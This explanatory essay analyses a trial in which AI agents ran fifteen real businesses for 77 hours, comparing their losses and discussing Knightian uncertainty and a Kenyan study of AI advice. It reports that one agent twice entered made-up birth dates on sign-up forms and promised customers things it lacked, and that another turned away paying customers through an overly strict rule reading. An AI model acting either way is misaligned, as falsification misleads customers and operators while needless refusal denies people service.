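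The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers. The agents had to sell something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot, deliver it within 24 hours and offer easy refunds. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
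| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, $2,742 in total, and that leaves out the cost of running the models.

Claude earned most of its revenue from familiar services. One business sold four energy-code reports to builders for $316, and another sold two orders of same-day funeral programmes for $338. The funeral business had the highest revenue of the 15 businesses but also the largest loss, $503, so it must have spent about $841. That is about $420 per order, compared with average revenue of $169 per order.

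Every sale came through Google's adverts. About 1.7% of clicks on Claude's adverts led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for businesses that people run. Eleven sales at that rate imply about 650 clicks, which would have brought in about $1,640 at a 4% rate. Claude's five businesses spent about $1,710 in total, so they would almost have broken even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil.

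This fits Knight's theory of profit, because rivals who offer the same services bid up the price of a click until a typical seller earns little from it.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it risked the least. It spent only about $65 per business on adverts and wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It asked for human help 21 times, although the trial was meant to run without any. It turned away paying customers because it read the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten all 15 businesses, and Astra calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), reports Andon Labs' view that Astra based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data.

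The conclusion turned out to be correct, but an agent that is always pessimistic would reach it in a good market too. Astra's lack of sales also doesn't show that its ideas were worse than Claude's. Claude made one sale for every $156 it spent. At that rate, Astra's $325 of adverts would have produced about two sales on average, and none about one time in eight.

Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent of the three. It completed tasks that the other models passed to a person, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Claude refused to enter a false date. The ranking doesn't reflect this difference, which could matter a great deal to the company responsible for the agent's contracts.

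### From the simulation to the open market

GPT-6 Astra gained about $15,000 in the simulated year, while its successor sold nothing in the open market. Much of that gap comes from the difference in trial length. $15,000 a year is about $41 a day, or $132 in 77 hours, and an agent would probably earn less at the start, before it had found good suppliers.

The two tests also leave different decisions to the agent. In Vending-Bench 2, the designers decided that there is a vending machine, where it stands and how customers respond to its prices. In Make Me a Million-Bench, the agents had to decide what to sell and to whom, and then get strangers to notice it. No designer had supplied these opportunities, whether one thinks of them as found or made.

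Across the real trials, agents did worse as the business became less standard. The office vending machines eventually made money, the shop and café were still losing money when journalists last reported on them, and the agents' own ideas all lost money. Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson sees the same pattern and thinks AI performs better in simpler operations.

Someone who believes in a Knightian limit would expect this result, but it could have other causes. Anthropic and Andon Labs spent months correcting Claudius's mistakes, and its customers worked in the same building as the fridge. The agents in Make Me a Million-Bench had three days and no regular customers.

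### How much fifteen losses can show

Make Me a Million-Bench would have counted some businesses as failures even though they later made a profit. Most new businesses are behind after three days. For example, one that costs $200 to set up and then earns $10 a day is $168 down after 77 hours, but it breaks even on day 20 and is $3,450 ahead after a year.

Human founders often fail too. In the United States, about a fifth of new businesses close within a year and about half within five years. These figures aren't a benchmark for a three-day trial, because closing isn't the same as losing money. A benchmark would require a group of people with the same money, tools, rules and time, and none of these trials included such a group.

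Fifteen losses are also compatible with some ability to make a profit. If each business had an independent 18% chance of a profit, all 15 would still lose money about one time in 20. Businesses devised by the same model probably share weaknesses, which makes the evidence weaker still.

The ban on contacting strangers left the agents dependent on adverts. People who start a business often find their first customers among friends and former colleagues, whom an agent doesn't have. Bottleneck Labs' trial is still a good reason to keep the ban. The timing may also have mattered, because Christmas raises demand for some products and can make adverts more expensive.

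### Advice to entrepreneurs in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues report an older experiment that did have a comparison group. They gave randomly selected Kenyan small-business owners an adviser based on GPT-4 to consult over WhatsApp, but the owners still made every decision.

Otis and colleagues found that the advice had no clear effect on average. Owners who were already doing well improved their results by just over 15%, while those doing badly did about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose different suggestions and carried them out differently.

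GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to current AI. The difference in how owners used the advice may persist with newer models. An owner given a list of sensible suggestions still has to judge which one suits their shop, and choosing badly can cost more than ignoring the list. But stronger owners may have had more money to spend on good suggestions, so the experiment doesn't prove that better judgment explains the difference.

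### A trial of judgment

In Make Me a Million-Bench, the agents exercised Knightian judgment. Claude put about $841 into funeral programmes without any data on how that business would do. This counts against the view that a program can't make such decisions, but it is harder to say whether the agents made them well. The results depend on both the choice of idea and the work of selling it, so Claude's low sales per click could come from weak ideas or from weak web pages.

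A better trial would separate choosing a venture from running it. People and AI agents would each propose and choose ventures, and one operating team would run them all without knowing who had chosen which. The ventures would include some that an independent panel judged to have many close precedents and some that it judged to be unlike anything on sale. Either side could decline to invest. The organisers would also launch a random sample of the rejected ideas to tell well-founded caution from pessimism.

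After two years, the results might look like this, with made-up figures:

| Who chose the ventures | Familiar ventures that made a profit | New ventures that made a profit |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 12% |
| AI agents | 25% | 6% |

AI agents and people both do worse on new ventures, but the agents go from 5 points ahead of people to 6 points behind. That 11-point swing would be evidence that uncertainty limits learned rules in particular. If both had fallen by the same amount, uncertainty would seem to limit everyone.

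The organisers would need about 330 ventures in each of the four groups, or 1,320 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting such a swing at the usual 5% significance level. At $5,000 each, the ventures would cost $6.6 million, not counting pay for the operating team. A large AI company could easily afford this.

Other difficulties are harder to solve with money. The panel would have to judge which ventures have close precedents, which is Knight's problem of classification. The share of ventures that make a profit doesn't reflect how large the profits are, and a few big successes could matter more than all the rest. After two years, companies would have replaced the models in the trial, though the gap between familiar and new ventures might change more slowly than the models' overall ability.
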